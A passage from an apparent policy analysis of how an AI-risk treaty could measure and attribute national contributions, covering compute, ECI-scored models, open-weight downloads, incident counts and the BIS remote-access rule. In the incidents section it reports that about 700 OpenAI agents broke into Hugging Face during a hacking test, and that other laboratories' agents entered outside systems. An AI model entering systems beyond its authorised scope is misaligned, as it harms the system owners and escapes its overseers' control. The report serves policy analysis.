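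Less data is available on training compute. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database of notable models, by year and country. The United States and China account for nearly all of it. If a model has developers in several countries, Poleg divides its compute equally among them, however much work each did.

This method can include only models that have a compute estimate, and the omissions are unlikely to be random. Analysts can estimate the training compute of many open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, from model size and the amount of training text. Developers of closed models often don't publish these figures. A developer that publishes nothing therefore lowers its own country's measured share and raises the shares of countries with more open developers, so a treaty that used these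 data would reward secrecy.

### How well compute tracks danger

Even a perfect count of chips would include many that have little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned about a third, but their frontier laboratories probably used only around half of that. The five developers with the most compute therefore had less than half of the world total. Much of the rest was used for tasks such as ranking advertisements and choosing what people see on Instagram.

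The range of 20 to 30 per cent mostly reflects uncertainty about the denominator, the number of chips running. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. About 16 million were running if the delay is three months, or about 12 million if it is six.

In the invented four-state example, State A's data centres do 50 units of training, State B's do 20 and State C's do 30. Suppose State C also has chips for recommending videos, with twice the capacity of its training chips. State C's chips then have a total capacity of 90 units.

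| Share by location | State A | State B | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow (training only) | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| Stock (all AI chips) | 31% | 13% | 56% | 0% |

Under the stock measure, C is responsible for more than half of the world's AI risk because it has so many chips recommending videos to its residents. C's government could reasonably object, but A could answer that those chips might train a model next year. Owners do change how they use their chips. In 2026, xAI rented out an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. The stock is a reasonable measure of what a state could do soon, so it is closer to a measure of capability than of contribution.

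The gap between the total stock of AI chips and the part used for frontier AI may shrink. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Within five years they would have about 80 per cent. Most AI chips would then be used by frontier developers, and chip stocks would be a much better indicator of frontier use than they are now.

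#### Training and serving

Frontier laboratories divide their compute between training models and serving them, or running finished models for users. Training creates new and possibly dangerous abilities, while serving determines how many copies of a model run, for whom, and with what access to the outside world. A state that trains no models can still host a million copies of one that helps people attack computer networks.

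A FLOP used for training may not be as dangerous as a FLOP used for inference, or the reverse. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 500 billion parameters needs about 10¹² FLOP per token. At that rate, the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the training example would generate 300 trillion tokens. Training a new frontier model could be more or less dangerous than using the same compute to generate those tokens with an old one, depending on what the new model can do and who is asking the old one for help.

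Peak speed is also a poor measure of serving capacity, which depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. If one state has mostly new chips and another mostly old ones, H100-equivalents will understate the first state's share of the world's agents.

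#### Better algorithms

A FLOP yields more capability every year as researchers find better training methods, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide traps the same amount of heat whether it comes from a new power station or an old one. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year (the rate is invented). A model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train could then be matched two years later with only about 3 × 10²⁵. A state could therefore produce a much more capable model each year while its training compute, and so its score, stayed the same.

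Within a single year, this would barely distort comparisons between states if they all used the same methods. But developers behind the leaders can save compute by copying them, for example through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress calls distillation a key reason why Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. ServerNews reports that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 16-fold lead equals about 21 months of growth. The comparison is rough, since the growth rate is for single models and the lead is for whole countries, but it suggests that measuring compute greatly overstates how far China is from the frontier.

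ChinaTalk also expects the gap in capability to be narrower than the gap in compute, partly because of distillation and stolen models. It adds that a developer still needs compute to run a copied model for many users. Compute may therefore be a better guide to how widely a state can deploy AI than to how capable its best model is.

#### One large run or many small ones

National totals also don't show how developers divide compute among training runs. One run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a hundred runs of 3 × 10²⁴ add up to the same amount, but only the first has much chance of producing something new and dangerous. The measure could instead count only runs above a threshold. The European Union's AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But as algorithms improve, dangerous models will fall below any fixed threshold, so regulators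 would have to keep lowering it. Each revision would change national scores and reopen the argument over them.

### The case for a rough measure

Defenders of compute can accept nearly all of this. They argue that a treaty needs a number that hostile governments can check, and that a rough number they can check may be better than an exact one that nobody can verify. The main alternative, testing what each state's models can do, measures the danger more directly. But the tester needs access to the model, the developer can withhold its best model, and two competent teams can get different results from the same system. Inspectors can count chips in a building without learning trade secrets about how the models work.

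How precise the compute estimates need to be depends on how the treaty uses them. The American share of located compute is about five times China's in the cluster data and about seven times in the import data. If the treaty only sorts states into tiers, this disagreement hardly matters, because the United States comes first by a wide margin in both. If it divides a bill of $1 billion in proportion to compute, China owes $150 million under the cluster data and about $100 million under the import data. The choice of data alone can therefore raise China's payment by about 50 per cent.

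The defence of chip stocks is weakest where it treats being easy to check as a substitute for being relevant. Even a perfect count of the chips in State C's video service would be almost no help in estimating the risk of catastrophe. Training compute is more relevant, but outsiders cannot estimate it well without the developers' records. A treaty could require developers to report it in confidence, which would make up for the lack of published figures, but a developer might lie.

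A count of a state's chips is most useful for checking its declared training compute, because the chips limit how much training it could have done. A million H100-equivalents, each running at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, can do about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. A state with that many chips could not have used more than this for training at home, whatever its developers reported. If it declared 10²⁷ FLOP of training, inspectors would know that this was about 8 per cent of what the chips could have done, and they could ask for evidence of how the remaining capacity was used.

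## Frontier models, open-weight releases and incidents as measures

A treaty could measure the outputs of AI development instead of compute, which is an input. It could count the frontier models that a state's firms develop, the models they publish for anyone to copy, or the incidents their systems cause. These are all closer to the harm than compute is. But models and incidents, unlike tonnes of carbon dioxide, are not all equally harmful.

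### Counting frontier models

The best-known count uses Epoch AI's database of notable models. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, attributes 50 notable models to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea, and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The United States has less than twice as many as China, although Epoch AI estimates that it has received about seven times as much AI compute as China.

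Epoch AI selects notable models by hand, and a model can qualify for its historical significance or citations as well as its performance, so a notable model is not necessarily a frontier model. The totals also depend on how firms divide their work into separate models. OpenAI has 19 entries for 2025 and Anthropic has 7, but few people would say that OpenAI is nearly three times as dangerous. Developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, so this count would imply that risk fell, even though the best models improved a great deal that year.

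A treaty would therefore need its own test for which models count as frontier models. The test could be based on training compute, performance, or how far a model trails the leading one.

Fixed compute thresholds go out of date as algorithms improve, and the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP already misses a model that is more capable than one it covers. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which puts it above the threshold. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese firm Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and falls below it. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one number, and GPT-4 scores 126. The best models have recently gained 14 ECI points a year, so the gap between the two equals about a year and a half of progress.

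A performance test avoids this problem, but the result depends heavily on where negotiators set the cut-off. The table below applies several cut-offs to 22 models with ECI scores, all from the first five months of 2026. The sample is incomplete, so the table illustrates the rules but does not give true national totals.

| Test | American models | Chinese models | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
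| No test | 13 | 9 | 41% |
| ECI of at least 145 | 13 | 8 | 38% |
| ECI of at least 150 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
| Within 8 points of the best model | 11 | 1 | 8% |
| Within 5 points of the best model | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Epoch AI's data give a compute estimate for only one of the 22, Kimi K2.5, so a compute threshold could not even sort them.

A fixed ECI threshold gradually stops distinguishing between states, because ordinary models pass it within a year or two. Counting only models within a set distance of the leading model's score keeps the list short. But a state can then score zero with models that would have been the most dangerous in the world a year earlier, because another state has moved further ahead.

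The scores are also imprecise. Kimi K2.6, the best Chinese model in the sample, has an uncertainty range of 148 to 159, which overlaps with the 156 to 167 range of the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro. Scores also change between editions of the data. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, has 140.5 in one edition and 143.1 in another. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and Britain in one edition, and under the United States alone in another, so a change in classification can add several frontier models to Britain's count or remove them.

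Experts disagree on how far China is behind the United States. By the ECI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Business Today (2026) reports that the AI Index concludes the gap "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. The two indices presumably use different tests, but percentages also make gaps look small. GPT-5.5 Pro's ECI score is only 5 per cent higher than Kimi K2.6's, but that is more than six months of progress at 14 points a year.

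#### Weighting models by capability

A plain count gives GPT-5.4 Nano, a small and cheap model with an ECI of 146, the same weight as GPT-5.5 Pro, which has an ECI of 159. One remedy is to give more capable models more weight. Suppose that in the four-state example, State A's firms release two models, with ECIs of 160 and 156. State B's firms release six, with ECIs of 152, 148, 148, 144, 144 and 144. States C and D have no releases.

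| Rule | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 25% | 75% |
| Weight equal to the score | 26% | 74% |
| Weight halves for every 14 points behind the best model | 37% | 63% |
| Weight halves for every 4 points behind the best model | 69% | 31% |

Using the score itself as the weight changes almost nothing, because every model scores around 150. The ECI has no natural zero, so a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80. The halving rules avoid this, but the choice between halving the weight every 14 points and every 4 points decides which state comes first. The right choice depends on how quickly danger grows with capability, which nobody has measured. The 4-point rule would be closer to the truth if only the most capable models could cause a catastrophe, while the 14-point rule would be closer if most of the danger came from ordinary criminals with adequate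 models.

### Open-weight releases

A developer that keeps its model's parameters private runs the model on machines it controls, so it can watch for misuse, block a user, fix a fault or switch the model off. After an open-weight release, it can do none of this for copies on other people's machines, and deleting the original file doesn't remove them.

Users also modify the models they download. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, can adapt a model to medical records or undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. It costs far less than building a model from nothing. A firm in State B could publish a model, a hobbyist in State D could remove its safeguards, and a criminal in State A could use the result. A measure that counts releases would add one to State B's total.

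Most of the available data come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models and assigned each to the region where its developer is headquartered. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. China had overtaken the United States only in the summer of 2025. Chinese models were the basis for 70 per cent of new derivatives (fine-tuned and otherwise adapted versions) in February 2026, while Europe's share had fallen to 4 per cent.

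These totals give China 56 per cent of downloads. Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share at 41 per cent for the year to March 2026, and The Decoder reports 44 per cent for 2025, counting only downloads in a model's first year. Much of the difference may come from models without a country. In The Decoder's figures, models from individual users and international groups account for 21 per cent of downloads. Leaving them out raises China's share to 56 per cent, which matches Lambert and Brand's data, though probably partly by luck. A treaty body would have to decide how to treat models that no state's firms released.

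Companies and platforms also publish conflicting figures. Rai's (2026) *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* reports that in August 2026 Alibaba claimed over 3 billion downloads in six months for its Qwen models. According to Hugging Face, Google had 418 million for the year and Meta 227 million. But The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* points out that Hugging Face counted only 2.05 billion downloads for Qwen, and 151,448 derivatives where Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. Alibaba has its own distribution site, which Hugging Face cannot track. If a treaty based states' duties on downloads, Alibaba would have a reason to quote the lower figure.

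Even an accurate download total would be a poor measure of danger. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, including repeated requests from automated software tests. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one download. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and most of these models are too weak to matter for catastrophe risk. When they compared large models only with others of similar size, two American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had 17 to 20 times the expected downloads. Two prominent Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7, had far fewer than expected.

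#### Whether openness should count against a state

Critics of open release argue that it spreads dangerous abilities to people nobody can supervise. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) describes a future of small, cheap and widely shared models that regulators cannot see and whose harms may be irreversible. Developers of closed models can cut off dangerous users. On this view, a state that allows open releases near the frontier adds more to global risk than one whose firms keep equally capable models private.

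Supporters reply that openness also spreads the means of defence. Researchers can examine an open model directly instead of asking its developer for access. A government can run one on its own hardware and adapt it under its own laws, which Hugging Face regards as a matter of sovereignty. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes the success of open models partly to lower costs and a desire for more control. Both organisations promote open software, so they could be expected to favour open models, but there are practical examples. When American AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators used a Chinese model, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*.

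The argument that open-weight releases allow outside scrutiny is weaker if developers publish only the parameters. Outsiders can test such a model and look inside it, but they cannot repeat the training to see where a dangerous ability came from. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

The two sides could agree on what to measure, even if they disagreed on the answer. The contribution of a release is the difference it makes:

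added risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Both terms account for whatever else is available, and for the benefits to defenders as well as the help to attackers. If defenders gain more than attackers, the added risk is negative and the release should lower the state's score.

A count of releases can differ greatly from this quantity. On 25 July 2025 Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scores 146 on the ECI. Eleven days later OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141. Each counts as one release, and OpenAI's model became very popular for its size. But a more capable open model was already available, so OpenAI's release probably added little dangerous capability. It may have added some, because gpt-oss-120b is smaller and easier to run.

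Timing matters for the same reason. Suppose open access to some dangerous ability adds 0.02 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe each month. State B's firm releases a model with that ability in January, and State A's firm would have released an equivalent in May anyway. State B's release brings the danger forward by four months and adds 0.08 percentage points. If State A's firm still releases its model in May, that release adds nothing. If State A's firm had never planned a release, State B would also be responsible for the later months, and its historical score would keep growing. The calculation therefore depends on a guess about what another country's company would have done.

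The risk added by an open-weight release also depends on the closed models already available. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, or 8 ECI points. An open release removes the developer's supervision, even if, as supporters of openness can argue, it mostly gives people what they could already rent. The risk added by an open release four months after a comparable closed model could therefore range from small, if closed developers catch hardly any misuse, to large, if they catch most of it.

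The four-month estimate is also uncertain. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would take about seven months to close. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains why such estimates vary. Laboratories release models every few weeks or months, so a trailing model's score rarely matches a leading model's exactly. An analyst has to either pick the leading model with the nearest score above or below, which biases the estimate up or down, or fit smooth lines through both sets of scores.

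### Recorded incidents

Incident counts seem to offer evidence of actual harm, which the other indicators lack, but counts vary widely between databases. The World Internet Conference figure of over 7,900 incidents in 2024 comes from an OECD monitor that gathers them from news coverage. The 2026 AI Index has only 362, according to a summary by Caixin Global (2026). The two figures may cover different years, but that could hardly explain a twentyfold difference. More likely, the databases use different criteria for what counts as an incident and for when several news stories describe the same one.

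Most incidents also have little to do with catastrophe. Negotiators could count only serious events, but these are so rare that a few in one week could double a state's score.

A worse problem is that the databases contain only what somebody reported:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × fraction reported

Suppose State A has 20 serious incidents in a year. It has a free press and a law that makes developers disclose incidents, so 80 per cent become public and the databases record 16. State B has 40, but only 10 per cent become public, so the databases record 4. State A looks four times as dangerous as State B, although it had half as many incidents. If the treaty based duties on the recorded count, State A could reduce its duties by repealing its disclosure law.

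Incident counts depend heavily on what developers disclose, as the break-in at Hugging Face shows. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents took part. If OpenAI had not disclosed its agents' role, incident databases might have recorded a cyberattack by unknown attackers, and no state's score would have changed. Most of the other known cases from 2026 in which laboratories' agents entered outside systems also came to light because a developer or an evaluator reported them. The Hugging Face case is also hard to count, because a database could treat the work of 700 agents as one incident or as hundreds.

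A lack of reported break-ins in a secretive state is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose State B has had either no such break-ins or three, and each would have a 5 per cent chance of becoming public. The chance that three break-ins all stay secret is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent, so silence is only about 1.2 times as likely if there were no break-ins as if there were three. In a state where each break-in has an 80 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that all three stay secret is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, so silence is 125 times as likely if there were none.

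A treaty could reduce the bias by requiring developers to report incidents but leaving those reports out of the score, and penalising only concealment. Similarly, American pilots can avoid some penalties by promptly reporting their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA. Under such a treaty, developers would report more honestly, but their reports would no longer measure a state's contribution. Incidents with foreign victims might still count towards the score, because the developer's government cannot stop a company abroad from announcing that somebody has broken into its systems. Tracing the intruder would be harder, and investigators may need the developer's own records to do it.

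## Counting compute across borders: host, owner and user

Whatever a treaty measures, it has to specify which state to attribute each unit to. This is difficult for compute because companies from several countries can take part in a single training run.

One example is a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips there for the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to a New York Times report cited by Tan (2026) in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Malaysian agencies were still checking the facts about Speedmatrix in November, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

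Suppose that Alibaba trained a model on those chips, and that Megaspeed owned them. A treaty could then count the compute in several ways.

| Rule | State that gets the score | In the Johor case | Duties that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Where the chips are | Malaysia | Admit inspectors, count chips, cut the power |
| Owner | Home of the company that owns the chips | Singapore, or Malaysia if the subsidiary counts | Make the company check its customers and keep records |
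| User | Home of the developer that trains the model | China | License the developer, require safety tests |
| Shared | Split among the three | All of them | Pay into a common fund |

The company that owns the chips usually also runs the cloud service. But Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers, according to Epoch AI.

A treaty could also assign compute to the states whose residents use the finished model, much as consumption accounting assigns emissions from steelmaking to the country that buys the steel. This might make sense for the compute used to answer users' questions, but it makes less sense for training compute, because the users' governments had no say in how the developer built the model.

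### Matching the rule to the duty

The host state can send inspectors into the building or cut off its electricity without anyone else's help, but it usually can't tell what the chips are computing. The owner's state can fine the company and make it record who rents its chips. The United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it, so the owner's government may learn more about a data centre than the host government can. The user's state can license the developer and demand tests of its models, and it keeps these powers when the developer moves to another data centre.

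A treaty does not need a single attribution rule for duties of this kind. In the four-state example, State B's firms do 10 units of training in State C. C could admit inspectors, the owner's state could require the cloud company to identify its customer, and B could license the developer. But if a treaty requires states to pay for compute, each unit should be charged only once, so the treaty needs either one attribution rule or an agreed way to split the charge.

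Suppose A's cloud companies own all the chips in A and C, and B's companies own the chips in B.

| Rule | State A | State B | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Owner | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| User | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared equally | 67 | 23 | 10 | 0 |

The host rule is best for A, and no other rule is better for B. A and B, which train all the models, could therefore agree to attribute 30 per cent of the compute to C, even though C has no AI developers.

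The last row gives each rule a weight of one third, but these weights have no obvious basis. Each of the three states could have stopped B's training in C on its own, since C could have cut the power, A could have forbidden the rental, and B could have refused a licence. Knowing who could have prevented the training therefore does not settle how to divide it among them.

### How the rules change real shares

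For the United States, counting compute by host or by owner makes little difference. About three-quarters of the compute in known AI clusters is on American soil. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. The full American share is higher, because other American companies, such as xAI, also own chips.

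An owner rule would still miss some of the most important developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, and Epoch AI's ownership figures attribute it to the cloud companies that supply it. Those companies are mostly American, so counting by owner barely affects the American total. It would greatly understate the total for a country whose developers rent from foreign companies.

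Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 per cent of the world total. Including them would raise China's share to between 8 and 9 per cent. The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

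Counting rented capacity raises China's share again. ChinaTalk's two estimates put remote access at a fifth and over a third of China's compute, which would make China's share by user roughly 11 to 13 per cent. This calculation is crude because the estimates cover different dates, but it suggests that a user rule could give China at least twice the score of an owner rule based on recorded sales.

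Smuggling also distorts the scores of third countries. By late 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, Bloomberg reported, but Nvidia could find the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the rest went to China, a count based on import records would attribute about 50,000 chips to the wrong host country.

#### Research on compute sovereignty

Researchers who study "compute sovereignty", a country's control over the AI compute it depends on, face the same attribution problem. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separate three levels: the amount of AI compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the firms that supply the chips. They apply these to nine public cloud providers that together hold about 70 per cent of the world market.

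The first two levels correspond to the host and owner rules, and the third concerns states like D. No level corresponds to the user rule, which is reasonable for a study of who controls infrastructure, but a country whose developers rent all their compute abroad would appear to have none.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, which seems to describe the same study, reports 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres). Only 132 regions, in 33 countries, had AI chips, and 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training. Counting public-cloud training compute toward the state that hosts it would therefore give most states a score of zero. But the study doesn't cover private data centres, and a count of regions doesn't show how many chips each one has.

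Earlier work by the same researchers called countries with enough infrastructure to develop AI the "Compute North", those that can mostly just run finished models the "Compute South", and the rest "Compute Deserts". But *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that judging sovereignty by where the infrastructure is can overstate a country's control, which also depends on ownership and supply chains.

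### The American rule on remote access

The United States has adopted a user rule, although for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, because nothing crosses a border. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could therefore rent them in Southeast Asia. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill to let BIS regulate such rentals. The bill has not become law, but BIS has issued its own rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority to impose all of that rule.

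The licence rule for overseas data centres with Chinese customers took effect on 19 November 2026 and also covers customers from Macau and 21 other countries. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would exceed the limit of about 760 H100s.

Several details would be useful to anyone drafting a user rule for a treaty:

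- BIS adds up capacity across data centres that work as one system, so an operator cannot escape the limit by spreading a customer over several sites.
- Chip sellers must find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre won't say, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use.
- The rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).
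- Compute used only to recommend products or content is exempt if the exporter reports it. A treaty with the same exemption could leave out State C's video-recommendation chips.
- Chips that are already abroad can need authorisation if their use changes, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, since chips installed there have never left the country. A treaty could not copy this part, because it would then omit the state with most of the world's compute.

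BIS also says that an older restriction, from 2023, already applied where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Such a test would be simpler for a treaty than measuring every customer's use, but the result would depend on how that use is split between data centres. If all 30 units in State C are in one data centre, A's firms use two-thirds of it, so all 30 would count for A. That gives A a score of 80 and B a score of 20. If B's 10 units are in a separate data centre, the scores are 70 and 30.

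US export rules also depend on the host country and the owner. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for, but shipments to companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier reports them. Two identical data centres in Johor, Malaysia, can therefore face different rules if only one has an American owner.

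The BIS rule on remote GPU access is meant to keep computing power from particular countries. It does not measure danger, since it does not cover what American or European customers do with the same chips. It does show how much private information regulators would need to count compute by user. Existing operators with Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so it is too early to know how many will disclose those customers.

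### Whether hosts should answer for foreign developers

American companies build data centres in the Gulf, Europe and Asia, so a host rule would score many states for work their own firms did not do. But those states have chosen to take part. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that builders there won $4.4 billion of data centre contracts in 2026.

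Hosts can also bargain. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the finances of a data centre with 100 megawatts of capacity. They found that a year's delay would cost an American one over $500 million, and that companies should be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to open a year sooner. A government with spare power and quick permits could therefore ask for a right of inspection in return. Without a host score, it would have less reason to ask, and a reckless developer could look for the least curious government. (A host score could also lead companies to move their data centres elsewhere just to lower it.)

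Hosts can reply that most of the money goes to others. Chips and other computing equipment, which cost much the same everywhere, make up most of the investment. In the model, a new 100-megawatt data centre earns nearly $200 million a month. Electricity in the United States generally costs less than a tenth of revenue, so the local power company would get less than $20 million. The host may also collect taxes, rents and wages, but its share of the profit could be far smaller than its share of the compute. It may also take on physical risk. Iran's military, for example, has publicly threatened OpenAI's Stargate data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

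The complaint about control is stronger. Malaysia's trade minister told the Malaysian newspaper The Star that his ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China, The Straits Times reports. An analyst said operators had never had to disclose these details and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators provide only a building and power for other companies' chips and may not know who the final user is.

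Malaysia is planning a law that would make data centres report their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. But the chip count would cover only chips under American export controls, so a treaty body that relied on it could miss Chinese-made ones. The government expects to put the bill to parliament in 2027 and has meanwhile told operators to follow the American rule.

Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments that want more say over their AI systems. These products can give a country more control over infrastructure and data, but they often only change how it depends on foreign companies.

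A host might also argue that its contribution to the risk is close to zero, because if it refused, the developer would train the same model somewhere else. But every host can make this argument, and accepting it from all of them would leave none responsible. The argument is also not quite true while power is scarce. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months to open in the Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, so a developer that lost its site could lose a year or more unless it found spare capacity elsewhere. The host's contribution would then be the risk from having the model earlier, which may be much less than the risk from having it at all.

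Counting every foreign training run against the host therefore seems too harsh, but the host probably shouldn't be free to ignore what happens in its data centres. A compromise would count foreign developers' compute only for the user's state, as long as the host admits inspectors and keeps a register of who rents the chips. If the host refused, the compute would count for the host as well. State C would score 0 if it cooperated and 30 if it did not. C would still depend on A's cloud companies for the register, so the treaty would have to oblige A to make those companies supply the records. A poor host might also need money and trained staff to check the records.

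## Deciding which state a developer belongs to

Counting compute toward the user's state works only if each developer has one identifiable home state, and developers often don't. A frontier developer is usually a group of companies, and its registered office, owners, managers and laboratories can be in four different countries. A treaty could use any of these links as its test of nationality.

### Four tests of a company's nationality

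International law has traditionally assigned a company to the state under whose law it is incorporated and where it has its registered office. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction* (1970). Barcelona Traction was a holding company, incorporated in Canada, whose subsidiaries supplied electricity in Spain. After a Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian investors, who by its account owned 88 per cent of the shares. The International Court held that only Canada could claim for harm done to the company. Its founders had freely chosen Canadian law, it had remained under that law for more than 50 years, and it kept its registered office, accounts and share registers in Canada.

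The court acknowledged that some states protect a company only if it has further links to them, such as management on their territory or a large shareholding by their nationals, but it found that no such test was generally accepted. The ruling also addressed only which state may complain when another state harms a company. Drafters of an AI treaty want to know which state should answer for the risks a company creates, and the ruling does not stop them from choosing a different test.

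A developer's country of incorporation is easy to check in a public register, but a company can easily change it without moving any researchers or chips.

A developer with a foreign parent belongs to one state by incorporation and another by ultimate ownership, which follows the chain of shareholders to the top. Suppose that, in the four-state example, one of State B's developers uses 10 units of training compute and is a subsidiary of a company in State A. By incorporation, A has 70 units and B has 30. By ultimate ownership, the subsidiary's 10 units count for A, so A has 80 and B has 20. States C and D have no developers, so they score zero under every test of nationality.

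This is simple if the parent owns all the shares. If it owns 60 per cent and investors in B own the rest, a treaty could count all 10 units for A, because a majority shareholder can usually appoint the board. It could also divide them 6 to 4, which gives A 76 and B 24. The gap between the two methods grows when ownership runs through a longer chain of companies. A company that owns 51 per cent of a second company, which owns 51 per cent of a developer, controls the developer but has only a 26 per cent interest in it (0.51 × 0.51).

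Control seems a better basis than shareholding, since the aim is to find a state that can influence the developer's decisions. Dividing a developer's score by shareholding would give a small score to every country whose pension funds own technology shares.

Governments have looked beyond where a company is incorporated when they thought their security was at stake. The court recalled in Barcelona Traction that enemy property laws in both world wars covered companies with enemy links, even those with the nationality of the state that passed the law. Under the American rule on remote access, a company's ultimate parent also matters.

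A management test assigns a company to the state where the people who run it make its main decisions. Tax authorities use it because companies like to register in low-tax countries. In 1906, the British courts held that De Beers, a diamond company registered and mining in South Africa, was resident in Britain for tax because its directors controlled it from London. A company is less likely to satisfy this test through paperwork alone, but its directors can fly elsewhere to meet, or meet by video. A subsidiary's directors may also do little more than approve what the parent has already decided.

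The last option is to look at where the researchers work. This is closest to the activity itself, and the state where they work can inspect the laboratory and interview the staff. Many companies already record their research spending by country to claim tax credits. But the treaty would have to define a researcher. Headcount is also a poor guide to importance, since five people who invent a training method may matter more than 500 who label data.

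The table shows how the 10-unit subsidiary affects the scores of A and B, while C and D stay at zero. The last row assumes that 60 per cent of the subsidiary's researchers work in B and 40 per cent in A.

| Test | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | 70 | 30 |
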